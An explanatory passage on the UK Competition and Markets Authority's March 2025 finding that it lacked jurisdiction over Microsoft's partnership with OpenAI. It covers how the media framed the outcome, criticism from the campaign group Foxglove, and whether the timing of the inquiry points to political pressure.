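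On 5 March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI, which had found new investors, bought compute elsewhere and made deals with other companies, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. There was therefore no new merger to review, and the CMA had no jurisdiction.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that it lacked jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, so it never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. It said that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean there were no concerns. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* nevertheless describes the outcome as clearance.

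Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called the outcome a sign that technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator. Critics also noted that the CMA had formally launched its inquiry only a day before the decision, as the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) confirms. The launch was a formality after 15 months of work, so the timing is weak evidence of political pressure. A more direct explanation for the decision is that Microsoft had relaxed its exclusive control over OpenAI's compute six weeks earlier. The CMA said the case was complex partly because the terms kept changing during the investigation.
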